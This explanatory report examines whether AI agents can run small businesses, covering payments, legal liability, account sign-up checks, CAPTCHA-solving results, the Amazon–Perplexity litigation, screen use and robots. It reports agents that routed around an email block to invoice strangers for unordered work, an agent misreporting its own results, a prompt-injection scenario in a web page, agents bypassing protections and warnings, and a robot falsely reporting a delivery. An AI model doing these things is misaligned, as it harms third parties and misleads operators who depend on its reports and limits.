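In a second trial, Bottleneck gave seven agents built on different companies' models $300 each and 72 hours. The entire prompt was "Make as much money as you can, starting now." Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that the agents earned nothing from customers, though one running on Grok 4.5 paid itself $5. Together, they spent about $360 of their $2,100. etailment's *KI-Agenten* (2026) reports that one agent spent $58 on advertising and got a single attempted order, for $19, which was never paid. Running the models cost about $2,833, nearly eight times what the agents spent,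 so a limit on card payments would have applied to only a small part of the total cost.

Andon Labs has since tried 15 agent-run businesses. Its *Make Me a Million-Bench* shows that they made 12 sales in total and that each lost between $18 and $503, so an agent that did nothing would have outperformed them all. According to SnipVote's *Make Me a Million-Bench* (2026), a machine-written summary, each agent had $1,000 and the trial lasted 77 hours. The summary credits GPT-6.2 Astra with the smallest average loss, $89, which came from avoiding advertising and selling nothing. The summary's averages match Andon's list.

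These trials show that an agent told to make money may keep finding uses for its payment tools long after it has run out of reasonable ideas. Agents that manage shops have also ordered far too much stock. But most people would also fail to start a profitable business in three days, so the trials don't show that an agent would botch a routine order from a known supplier.

### Receiving money

In the second Bottleneck trial, the agents' charges were more alarming than their spending. An agent running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 had been emailing strangers about a paid service that checks software for problems. When email providers blocked it, the agent switched to sending invoices through Stripe, because Stripe emails them to the customer. It billed 50 people a total of $12,350 for work they hadn't ordered. The Grok agent did the same and billed strangers $81. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents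 and cancelled every invoice.

The $300 limit didn't prevent this, because an agent can request payment without having any money. An operator who lets an agent collect payments therefore needs a separate restriction, such as allowing it to issue invoices only for orders that customers have placed.

Apart from such abuse, collecting money is technically easy. Andon Labs gave four agents $20 each to run online radio stations and let them buy songs and accept payments. In five months, the agents earned a few hundred dollars in total and spent it on more songs, according to Bug's *Može li umjetna inteligencija samostalno voditi radio stanicu?*.

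The money belongs to whoever holds the account, not to the agent, because the law doesn't treat software as a person who can own things. A bank will want to identify that person or company before opening the account. *A business with nobody at the desk*, on Running Unattended (the site of an anonymous project that sells a guide to running agents), describes the usual arrangement, in which a person opened the accounts, then gave the agent a prepaid card and left it to choose what to sell. Creating a stablecoin wallet doesn't require a bank, so an agent could receive money there with nobody's name attached, but it still couldn't legally own the money.

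If the corner shop's agent sells candles online, the profit is taxed as the operator's income, whether or not the operator knew about the sales. The operator may also owe sales tax or VAT where the customers live, and has to keep records that explain each payment. An agent can do much of this bookkeeping, but if it gets the tax return wrong, the tax office will pursue the operator.

When several companies handle a sale, the "merchant of record" is the business that legally sells to the customer and is usually responsible for refunds and sales taxes. OpenAI specifies that it is not the merchant of record under ACP. A shop that sells through ChatGPT therefore keeps these duties even though the customer never visits its website.

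### Who pays when the agent buys the wrong thing

If an agent stays within its instructions and makes a bad choice, the operator almost certainly bears the loss. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, programs can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed the deal. If the seller delivers what the agent ordered, the operator has to rely on the seller's returns policy. EU consumers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days, but a shop buying stock doesn't have this right.

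It is less clear who pays if the agent exceeds its instructions. US law limits a credit card holder's liability to $50 for unauthorised use, meaning use without actual, implied or apparent authority. A cardholder who lends a card to a friend usually can't call the friend's overspending unauthorised, because the seller had good reason to think the friend was allowed to use it. A court might treat an agent like the friend, or as a tool through which the cardholder acted, but neither comparison helps the operator much. A signed mandate might help, because the firms that check it have notice of the agent's limits, but this would depend on contracts and card network rules as well as the law.

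Responsibility for a payment is harder to settle when someone has manipulated the agent. Suppose a seller hides text in a web page telling visiting agents to buy the most expensive model, and an agent obeys. The operator gave the agent the card but never agreed to that purchase. The seller has probably committed fraud, but the operator may not recover much if the seller has disappeared. Whether the bank has to refund the operator depends on whether the payment counts as authorised, and payment laws written for people are unclear on that point.

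The operator could also try to recover the money from the company that made the agent. Software companies' terms usually limit such claims, though consumer law can override some limits. The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to products sold from December 9, 2026, cover injury, damaged property and lost data caused by software. They don't help someone whose only loss is the price of the wrong shelves.

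## Can an agent open accounts and prove who it is?

An agent needs accounts before it can do much of the work of running a shop. The bank, the wholesaler's website and the platform where the shop sells candles each have a sign-up form, but filling it in is rarely the hard part. In *I Let an AI Agent Set Up My Payout Account*, a developer called sai-builder describes an agent that entered payout details on a site for selling digital products. It looked up the bank and branch codes, wrote the owner's name in several scripts, split the address into the right fields and corrected whatever the form rejected. The owner had already logged in and had to supply the account number, date of birth and home address, which the agent couldn't have found. sai-builder concludes that "labor is delegable, identity is not", though the post describes no attempt at an identity check. This is a single case, and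 its author sells prompts for agents.

### What the checks test

Websites and institutions use a range of checks to decide who may open an account.

| Check | What the applicant has to show | Skill, or a person who answers for the account? |
|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA puzzle | That they can do a small task meant to be hard for programs | Skill |
| Background CAPTCHA | Nothing directly; the site judges how the visit looks | Neither |
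| Email reputation | A mailbox from a provider the site trusts | Neither |
| One-time code | Control of a phone number or an app | Access, and indirectly a person |
| KYC | An identity document and a matching live face | A legal person |
| National electronic identity | Approval from the registered holder | A legal person |
| Signature | Agreement to be bound | A legal person |

One-time codes are the hardest to classify. An agent can easily type in six digits, and an operator can give it a phone number. But many countries make phone companies record who buys a SIM card, so the number can lead back to a person if something goes wrong.

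KYC ("know your customer") checks are the identity checks that banks and some other firms make before opening an account. Laws against money laundering require them, so a bank can't waive them for an agent that seems trustworthy. An online check usually compares a photograph of a passport with a live video of the applicant's face. For a company account, the bank generally also asks who owns or controls the company.

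In some countries, other services can rely on a bank's identity check. Sweden's BankID is an app that banks issue to customers with a Swedish personal identity number. The holder confirms each login or signature with a code, fingerprint or face scan, and Swedes use it for everything from tax returns to collecting parcels. An operator who has BankID can approve a step in seconds but has to be there each time, so the agent can't complete those steps unsupervised. Without such an operator, the agent may be unable to use a bank, deal with the tax agency or sign a lease, all because it lacks this one form of identity.

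### How well models solve CAPTCHAs

CAPTCHA puzzles work only while people find them much easier than programs do. In May 2025 this was still largely true. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) tested agents on 20 kinds of modern puzzle and left out distorted text, which simple programs could already read. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles on average. Even the best agent, which ran on OpenAI's o3, did far worse.

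By June 2026, the best model had come close to that level, though on different puzzles. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten kinds of puzzle. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 74% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 70%. Opus 4.6 read distorted text perfectly but selected icons in the right order only 56% of the time. Clutter on the surrounding page lowered its overall score to 79%. Five of the puzzles had harder versions, on which its score fell from about 98% to 62%.

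The largest drop came when the test also checked how the agent had worked. On eight kinds of puzzle, a stricter version accepted correct answers only if the agent's recorded actions were consistent with solving the puzzle as intended.

| Model | Correct answer | Correct answer and acceptable behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 66% | 26% |
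| Grok 4 | 51% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30% | 5% |

Opus 4.6 went from first place to third, so finding the answer and behaving acceptably seem to be partly separate skills. Developers have since released stronger models, which probably do better at both. But an operator couldn't use even a perfect score to predict how often an agent could open an account on a real site, because Song and colleagues applied fixed rules to each puzzle and did not try to reproduce a commercial bot detector, which can also use information from outside the puzzle.

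### Why puzzle-solving matters less than it did

Puzzles are a weak defence against mass sign-ups once programs can solve them, because a program that solves one can solve thousands. A site can limit mass sign-ups better by asking for something scarce, such as a phone number or a passport. It can also judge the visit itself instead of setting a puzzle, so that being better at puzzles doesn't help a model. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 does this by giving each visit a score between 0 and 1 in the background, and the site decides what to do about low scores.

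*168 Cycles Blocked*, an undated post that an agent apparently wrote about its own work, describes nine goals that were blocked because the agent could not obtain its own credentials (accounts, keys and logins). It had run for about 33 days and completed 27 of its 41 goals. The freelance marketplaces Upwork and Fiverr rejected its sign-ups because of a low background score. The agent also had three articles ready but could not publish them on Dev.to, a blogging site. Dev.to lets software publish articles only with a key from an existing account, and the only way to open an account is through a web form. The agent needed the same account for another goal, joining discussions on the site.

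This is also a single case, and the agent was judging itself. It attributed none of its blocked goals to its own mistakes, and it once gave the blocked share as 78%, although nine of 41 is 22%. Some of the missing credentials had nothing to do with sign-up checks. The agent lacked the key to its own mailbox and the address of its own database, which the operator could presumably have supplied. The nine goals were therefore blocked partly by a lack of help from the operator and partly by websites' sign-up checks.

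Another undated case comes from *The Signup Wall*, written by the agents that run a small studio called Field Notes Studio. They report that image puzzles stopped them at the code-hosting sites GitHub and GitLab. Codeberg, a similar site, rejected their email address because it treats the domain as disposable. Other services required a code sent by text message. The studio argues that all these checks test identity, not ability. This seems right for the email and phone checks, but the agents failed the image puzzles because their tools couldn't solve them, and better tools might.

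The studio estimates that a person needs about two minutes to complete such a sign-up, after which the agents can use the account unaided. The practical solution is therefore for the operator to open the accounts in advance. This makes the operator responsible for them, and a site whose terms forbid automated use may still close them. If the agent hires a stranger to open an account, the stranger may be held responsible for it without knowing what it is for.

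### Why an agent can't be the account holder

Legal personality is the capacity to have rights and duties under the law, such as owning property, owing money and being a party to a lawsuit. People and companies have it but software doesn't, so the shop's agent can't own the money it earns or be the tenant on a lease.

Courts deal with this by attributing what software does to someone else. Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to compensate him. The chatbot was far simpler than today's agents, but the tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on that. US rules that let programs form contracts similarly bind the person who uses the program.

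The same logic applies to signatures. US federal law defines an electronic signature as a sound, symbol or process that a person adopts with the intent to sign. Under EU law, only human beings can make electronic signatures, and companies use electronic seals instead. An agent can type a name under a lease or click "I accept", and doing so may well bind the operator if the operator authorised it.

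In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most advanced robots legal status as "electronic persons". More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, partly because manufacturers could use the status to escape responsibility, and the Commission did not take up the idea. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that US company law may already allow software to control a company that has no human members. Even if he is right, the company would hold the account, not the agent, and a bank that asked who controlled the company would probably refuse to open the account.

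### Is the user's permission enough?

A website may object to an agent using a person's account, even if that person opened the account and gave the agent the login. Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company, are fighting over this in the US courts. Perplexity's Comet browser has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon through the user's own account. Amazon told Perplexity to stop, objecting particularly that the Assistant did not identify itself as an agent. If it had, Amazon could have blocked it. In November 2025, Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

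A district court initially sided with Amazon, issuing a preliminary injunction against Perplexity on March 9, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The court found that Amazon would probably win because Amazon had not authorised the access, even if its customers had. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) recalls calling the decision "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the law to agents.

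The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction on August 4, having put it on hold during the appeal. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, this was the first federal appeals court ruling on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms. The anti-hacking law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, reasoned that "whoever" means a person, and that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court therefore had to decide which person had accessed Amazon's computers.

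The court concluded that the user had accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help, because Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon directly. The browser on the user's computer requests pages from Amazon, and the Assistant sends screenshots of those pages to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next. The court also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary customers to criminal charges for helping Perplexity.

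The court found that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers at all, so it did not have to decide whether a customer's permission overrides Amazon's refusal. In 2016, the same court had found Power Ventures liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though Facebook's users had agreed to the messages. In that case, the court had assumed that the company accessed Facebook's computers. Smith also left open whether Perplexity could be liable on different facts or under other laws, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

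Amazon then asked the full court to reconsider (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the court left the ruling in place on September 10 (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). Later that month, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. It also began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law, as Constantin (2026) observes in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice that unauthorised agents violate the Conditions of Use those customers had agreed to.

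In the latest ruling, reported on December 1, a federal judge in California cut some of Amazon's amended claims against Perplexity but allowed those about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). At a hearing in November, the judge had indicated that a claim about the actions of Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). The surviving claims may depend on whether Perplexity itself did more of the work than the appeals court believed. The judge has not decided whether Amazon is right.

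Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. Perplexity defends users' right to choose their own AI. Both companies have money at stake, since Amazon sells its own agents and, as Perplexity points out, an agent doesn't look at advertising. For now, a user's permission seems to protect an agent's maker from a hacking claim if the agent works through the user's own browser. That permission doesn't oblige the shop to serve the agent, so an operator who relies on a personal login could lose access at any time.

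### Proposals for identifying agents and people

Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard, would let a website recognise an agent without guessing from its behaviour. The company that runs the agent publishes a public key, and its software signs every request with the matching private key. The website checks the signature and decides whether to serve the agent. A valid signature shows whose software sent the request, but not which customer the agent is acting for or whether it will behave well.

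An agent that identifies itself is easier to block, so companies may not sign their agents' requests unless websites offer something in return, such as fewer CAPTCHAs. Small developers may lose out if websites admit only the agents of a few large companies. Anyone can publish a key, but newcomers can build up a good record only if some sites let them in without one.

Other proposals would identify the particular agent and whoever is responsible for it. Chan and colleagues suggested in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) that individual running copies of an AI system be given identifiers linked to information such as past incidents. A wholesaler who received an absurd order could then trace it. South and colleagues proposed in 2025 that agents carry credentials recording which user delegated a task to them and with what limits. Such a credential could prove that an Amazon customer gave an agent permission,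 but Amazon could still refuse the agent access.

If an agent used the same identifier on every site, companies could piece together what its user buys, reads and asks about. The usual proposal is to give the agent a different identifier on each site and reveal the user's name only in a dispute. This protects privacy but makes it harder for one site to warn others about an agent that misbehaves.

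Personhood credentials, which Adler, Hitzig and colleagues described in 2024, are issued to people rather than agents. An issuer, such as a government, checks that the applicant is a real person who doesn't already hold one of its credentials. The person can then prove to a website that they hold a valid credential without revealing their name. The website sees a pseudonym that works only there, so it can limit each person to one account but can't link it to the person's pseudonyms on other sites. People could also use their credentials to vouch for agents acting on their behalf.

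Critics worry about what people would have to hand over to get such a credential. World, a company that Sam Altman co-founded, issues one after scanning a person's irises, and regulators in several countries, including Spain and Kenya, have ordered it to stop collecting iris data. Credentials based on official documents require no scan but exclude the roughly 800 million people who, the World Bank estimates, have no official identification. Advocates suggest having several issuers that accept different kinds of evidence, and keeping other ways to sign up. Both measures would reduce exclusion, but someone could then collect a credential from each issuer, and bots could try to use the other sign-up methods.

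People could also sell or lend their credentials, so a valid one doesn't show that its rightful holder is using it. The credential may be enough for a forum that only needs to know that each account belongs to a different person, but it can't replace KYC because it hides the holder's name, which a bank has to know.

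## How well can an agent see, and can it work through a robot?

Once the operator has opened the accounts, the agent has to use them, usually through web pages and apps designed for human eyes and hands. Outside the computer, it needs to understand rooms and objects and have a machine to move the objects.

### From a screenshot to a click

An agent that works through a screen sees a series of still pictures. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes a typical arrangement. The model receives a screenshot, sometimes with an accessibility tree, which is a text description of the page's buttons and fields that screen readers also use. It replies with a mouse movement, a click, a scroll or typed text. To click, it typically writes a position as two numbers, such as 640 pixels across and 212 down. The harness clicks there and takes another screenshot. The agent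 can't correct its aim while the pointer moves, as a person does, so it finds out only afterwards whether it hit the right spot.

An agent can recognise the right button and still miss it. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) gives the example of AppAgent, a system for operating smartphones, where a small error in position could make a correct choice fail. High-resolution screens can make this worse. Suppose the harness shrinks a screenshot to a third of its width before the model sees it. A close button 18 pixels wide becomes six pixels wide, and a click aimed four pixels to the side of its centre in the smaller image lands 12 pixels to the side on the real screen, outside the button.

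ScreenSpot-Pro tests whether a model can find small targets in professional software. When researchers released it in early 2025, the best model found 18.9% of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 92.7% for the model of that name, up from 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI measured its own models, but the gain is large enough that misclicks, like those that kept an AI Village agent from listing a product, should become much rarer.

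Dragging is harder than clicking because the agent has to hit two points. If it had an independent 92.7% chance of hitting each one, about 86% of its drags would start and end in the right place. The page may also change during the drag, but an agent that sends the whole drag as one action sees only the result. A person moving a price slider can watch the number beside it and stop at $40. The agent can often type the number instead.

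More accurate aim doesn't help an agent if the target moves before it can click. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of long computer jobs by XLANG Lab and its collaborators, includes a task on a travel-booking site where a pop-up keeps moving around the page. The agent works out the close button's position correctly, but the pop-up has moved by the time the agent clicks. People close it easily. A faster model would miss less often, and a small program that tracked the button could probably solve the problem completely.

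### Finished and half-finished work

The first OSWorld, from 2024, is now too easy to show much about the best agents. Its tasks take a person about two minutes each, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on a revised version. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours each.

In one of them, the agent files an expense claim on an old web portal. It has to read the rules in a PDF, find receipts in an email account, match them to bank charges and recover the employee's details from an earlier report. A new email arrives partway through and changes what the agent should claim. The evidence also contains an inconsistency that the agent should raise with the user, who is played by another model.

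The researchers host their own copies of 31 web services, partly to avoid the bot detectors on real sites. The scores therefore don't reflect many of the obstacles that agents meet when they try to open accounts on real sites.

The tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. At launch in June 2026, the best agent, running on Opus 4.8, passed every checkpoint in 20.6% of tasks. Its partial score, which gives credit for each checkpoint passed, was 54.8%. The agent cost about $72 per task.

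OpenAI later reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which isn't directly comparable with the earlier result, where agents finished a fifth of the tasks. The newer figure is a partial score rather than the share of tasks finished, comes from a later release of the test, and covers only the tasks that work without internet access. *RSIAgent* (2026), which uses the same subset, counts 82 such tasks.

The same partial score can correspond to very different completion rates. If an agent completes a share B of the tasks and averages a score of m on the rest, its partial score is B + (1 − B) × m. For Opus 4.8, m is about 43%. If Astra did equally well on the tasks it left unfinished, its reported partial score of 72.6% means it completed about 52% of the tasks. If it averaged 65% on the unfinished tasks, it completed only about 22%.

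OpenAI also gives partial scores on the same subset for GPT-5.6 Sol (65.7%) and Claude Opus 5 (70.2%), so Astra's lead is modest. Astra improved more on speed, taking roughly 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulations, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Full completion is usually the more useful measure for an unsupervised agent, because nobody is there to finish the job. An expense claim with 25 of 27 details right may still be rejected. Partial scores are more useful to an operator who plans to check and complete the work.

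Agents in the June tests failed mostly because they forgot constraints, overlooked messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, or submitted work without checking it. They could click and write code, and most failures had little to do with vision. The agents spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from and repairing mistakes. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes and none of those that take more than 163 minutes.

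Even among tasks that take a skilled person less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for the agents and 44% were hard. Many of the hard ones required quick reactions or checking an edited image or video by eye. METR's time horizons, which mostly measure software tasks by how long they take a person, may therefore be a poor guide to how well agents work on a screen.

Agents can avoid some of these problems by bypassing the screen. GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its effort to code, files and direct requests to software. This was efficient, but in a purchase-order task it overwrote a protected row by editing the spreadsheet's underlying file. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of their 216 runs. Such shortcuts skip the warnings that screens often show, and agents can ignore even the warnings they see. One agent repeatedly force-quit an office program and dismissed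 its document-recovery warnings.

### Phone screens

Many services work best, or only, through a phone app. *PhoneHarness* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) let a phone agent tap the screen, run typed commands on the phone, or call outside tools for jobs such as sending email. The study tested the same model, Seed2.0-Pro, with and without this system.

| Type of task | Number of tasks | Model alone | With PhoneHarness |
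|---|---|---|---|
| Settings, contacts and other phone functions | 30 | 83.3% | 96.7% |
| Within a single app | 30 | 76.7% | 63.3% |
| With help from search, email or document tools | 35 | 28.6% | 74.3% |
| Across several apps | 29 | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| All tasks | 124 | 62.1% | 75.0% |

Both columns use the same model, so the gain must come from the tools and software around it. Nearly all of the gain comes from tasks that can be done reliably without using the screen. The full system did worse on tasks within a single app, though only by four tasks out of 30.

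Li and colleagues built both the system and the test, and they chose many tasks that suit a mixture of tools, so an operator's own tasks may benefit less. The remaining failures often involved long sequences of taps, copying between apps, advertisements, login screens and permission requests. An operator could handle logins and permissions in advance, as with accounts. In a separate safety test, the agents refused 80% to 90% of dangerous actions, depending on which models ran them, which is too low to leave such an agent unsupervised on a phone with a banking app.

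### Rooms and clocks

Unlike the buttons on a web page, the doors in a room usually have no labels. If the operator photographs the shop, the agent has to work out which pictures show the same wall and whether the door in one leads to the storeroom in another.

*Blueprint-Bench* (Petersson, Backlund and colleagues, 2025) tested models by asking them to turn photographs of apartments into floor plans. Most scored no better than a random baseline. The second version, described in Epoch AI's *Blueprint-Bench 2*, gives an agent about 20 photographs of each of 50 apartments and a notepad that it keeps from one apartment to the next. A score of 0 is as good as random, and 1 is a perfect plan. People scored about 0.59 on a subset of the apartments, so they also get a good deal wrong.

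The scoring mainly compares which rooms connect, along with details such as the number of rooms and doors. It ignores rotation and reflection, so a mirror image of the correct plan gets full marks. That is reasonable for testing whether an agent understands how an apartment fits together, but a robot that followed the mirror image would turn left where it should turn right. A high score also wouldn't show that the agent can tell whether a 90-centimetre fridge fits in an alcove, so the operator should measure the alcove. An agent without photographs has even less information, like the one managing a café that sketched a street it had never seen.

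Reading an analogue clock requires judging small angles. The minute hand moves six degrees a minute and the hour hand half a degree, and a model that confuses the two hands can be wrong by hours. On ClockBench, a 2025 test with 180 clock faces, people read about 89% correctly and the best model about 13%. Newer models probably do better. The same weakness could affect reading pressure gauges and dial thermometers, where errors might be more serious. For a shop fridge, the operator can buy a cheap digital sensor that reports the temperature as a number.

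### What happens between two looks

To follow live video, an agent must notice when something changes. Many systems do this by sampling frames. In 2025, for example, Google's Live API, which lets a model watch a camera, took in one frame per second. That rate is enough to see a customer walk to the counter but could easily miss a hand slipping a chocolate bar into a pocket.

Agents that run for days usually look much less often, because every look costs money. Suppose the shop's agent checks the camera every ten minutes. A customer who comes in at a random moment and stays for four minutes has a 40% chance of appearing in a picture. For any event shorter than the gap between looks, the chance of being seen is its length divided by the gap. Looking every five minutes would raise the customer's chance to 80% but roughly double the cost.

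Even a better model can't observe an event that its inputs don't capture. It may infer from a later picture that somebody took the last tin, but not who took it or whether they paid. Agents that work from screenshots can also miss events that last only seconds. In OSWorld 2.0, the harness paused for three seconds after every action, so a message that appeared and vanished during the pause might never show up in a screenshot.

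Some changes stay visible after they happen. An email, for example, stays in the inbox, so an agent that looks again will see it. When the agents in OSWorld 2.0 missed new messages of this kind, it was usually because they didn't check or didn't revise their plan. Checking more often helps with the first problem but not the second.

An operator can also have a simple program watch continuously and start the model when something happens. For example, a door sensor can detect customers coming in, and a temperature alarm can monitor the fridge. This costs little and works quickly, but somebody has to decide in advance what to watch for, and the program will miss anything else, such as a leaking pipe.

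### Planners and controllers

A robot has to react to changes faster than a screen agent does. If a tin starts to slip, the gripper has to tighten within a fraction of a second, long before a large language model could process an image and generate a reply.

Engineers often divide control of a robot between a language model, which plans steps such as "pick up the tin", and a controller, which turns each step into joint movements and keeps correcting them. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) describes this design in robots from Figure and Google DeepMind, and points out that companies use much smaller planning models than the strongest available. Figure's had seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A small model replies faster, and the paper argues that for jobs like unloading a dishwasher, the movements were harder than the planning.

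Vision-language-action models, or VLAs, turn images and language into robot movements. To build one such model, RT-2 (2023), Google DeepMind took a model trained on pictures and text from the web and trained it further on recordings of robots at work. The engineers wrote each movement as a short string of numbers for how far to move the hand, how to turn it and how far to close the gripper. The model learned to produce these strings the same way it produces words.

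A robot controlled by a vision-language-action model (VLA) can use knowledge that nobody demonstrated to it. A model that has seen many pictures of dinosaurs online can pick out a toy dinosaur even if no robot in its training data ever held one. In situations missing from the robot recordings, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for its predecessor. But the largest version of RT-2 chose movements only one to three times a second. Later VLAs produce a short sequence of movements at a time. π0, from Physical Intelligence, can control a robot up to 50 times a second.

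A VLA can control a robot under the direction of a separate planner, so either one may cause a failure. If the robot is putting a tin on a shelf, for example, the planner may choose the wrong shelf or the VLA may drop the tin.

### A robot that delivers butter

To test the planner alone, Sharrock and colleagues at Andon Labs used a wheeled robot with no arms, which therefore needed no VLA. Ordinary navigation software avoided obstacles and drove to points on a map, while a language model decided where to go, took photographs and exchanged messages with people. The job was to "pass the butter" in an office standing in for a home. Six models tried each of six tasks five times. Three people then did the tasks through a web page with the same tools, without knowing the layout in advance.

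| Task | Best result by any model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Find the packages near the exit | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds butter | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the user has moved and ask where they are | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the user confirms taking the butter | 20% | 67% |
| Reach the kitchen in stages of at most four metres | 60% | 100% |
| Make the whole delivery | 40% | 100% |

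Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average of any model, 40%, while people averaged 95%. With five attempts per task, one success changes a task's score by 20 percentage points, so the order of the models means little, but the gap between the models and people is too wide to be due to chance.

Even Claude Opus 4.1's 60% for route planning overstates its ability to plan a route. According to Sharrock and colleagues, the models kept choosing points along a straight line to the kitchen that passed through walls. After several failed attempts, the robot sometimes drifted around a corner and ended up close enough to finish.

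The failures need different remedies. One model reported delivering the butter, then drove off to its charger six seconds later. The operator could prevent this with a harness rule that keeps the robot in place until somebody confirms. It's harder to write a rule for judging where a wall is. In another run, Claude Opus 4.1 turned left and right to get a better view of a bag, lost its bearings and gave up. Extra robotics training didn't obviously help. Google's specialised model, Gemini ER 1.5, scored 27%, below the general model.

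The robot also drove off the edge of some stairs. The models didn't avoid stairs until the researchers told them they were controlling a wheeled robot. Even then, one model moved the robot closer to the stairs to photograph them as a warning to people, and the robot fell. A text instruction can supply a missing fact about the robot's body, but it doesn't make the model better at judging distance.

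All the models date from 2025, and current ones may do considerably better. Several of the tasks required reading a map and acting on photographs, and developers are also improving these skills for screen work.

### Programming a robot dog

An agent can also write a program for the robot beforehand, which can then react many times a second without waiting for the model. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested how much Claude helped people to do this. In August 2025, two randomly assigned teams of four Anthropic employees with little experience of robots each had a day to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. They had to use the manufacturer's controller first, then their own program, and finally get the robot to find and retrieve the ball by itself.

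The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was at the start, when the teams had to connect a laptop to the robot and its sensors. The other team believed a false claim it found online, abandoned the easiest method and eventually needed a hint from the organisers. Neither team got the robot to retrieve the ball by itself.

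The Claude team also told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, forgetting that the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser caught the robot and switched it off. The team later trained the robot to find a green ball, but it had trouble when the ball lay on green artificial grass. A person in the room can easily fix mistakes like these.

Anthropic acknowledges that two teams make a very small sample. The employees also used Claude every day, so those who had to work without it may have struggled more than people who had never relied on it.

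Claude Opus 4.1, the model in the first trial, could not do the work alone. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the programming tasks with Opus 4.7 and no human team. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, Opus 4.7 took an average of 9 minutes and 35 seconds, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without Claude. It also wrote about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude.

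Opus 4.7 still couldn't get the ball back. Its program moved the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but didn't control it well enough. To succeed, the program has to detect where the ball went after each nudge and adjust the next one. Human volunteers managed this with a hand-held controller after some practice, and a researcher with more robotics experience has since written a program that does it. Ilie and colleagues think that current Claude models could probably do the same with more time and better supporting software.

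A researcher supervised this run, plugging in the laptop, approving the model's commands and allowing it to move to each new task. The comparison also favours Claude, since the people were beginners who had to choose among conflicting instructions. Even so, in less than a year Claude went from failing to connect to the robot to connecting within minutes. Operators who rely on agents being unable to use unfamiliar equipment should expect to lose that protection quickly.

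### Robots in unfamiliar places

A robot that stocks one shelf well in a laboratory may fail in a shop with darker floors or a different brand of tin. Viewers can learn little about this from companies' videos, because they can't see how many attempts failed or whether a person was controlling the robot remotely.

Physical Intelligence reported in April 2025 that robots running its π0.5 model could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. The company found that training in about 100 homes brought the model's performance close to that of a model trained in the test homes. This suggests that a robot can learn to work in new places without training in each one, but the company chose the tasks and ran the tests itself.

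An earlier model did less well in independent tests. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tried a version of π0 on tasks they set up themselves. Over more than 300 trials, it got about 42% of the way through a task on average. It sometimes froze partway, and changing the wording of an instruction could alter the result. As in OSWorld 2.0, progress isn't the same as completion, and a robot that stops halfway through a task may have done little useful work.

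RoboArena, also from 2025, is a fairer way to compare models. Researchers at seven institutions set up their own scenes around the same type of robot arm and judged pairs of models without knowing which was which. A company can't tune its model for scenes it hasn't seen. But the method mainly ranks models, so a model can come first and still perform poorly.

Human intervention can hide how little a robot does by itself. When a *Wall Street Journal* reporter tried the household robot NEO in October 2025, an employee of its maker, 1X, controlled it remotely. The robot still took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. Since a person supplied the judgement, the delay must have come mostly from the robot's body and the remote controls, which a better language model wouldn't fix.

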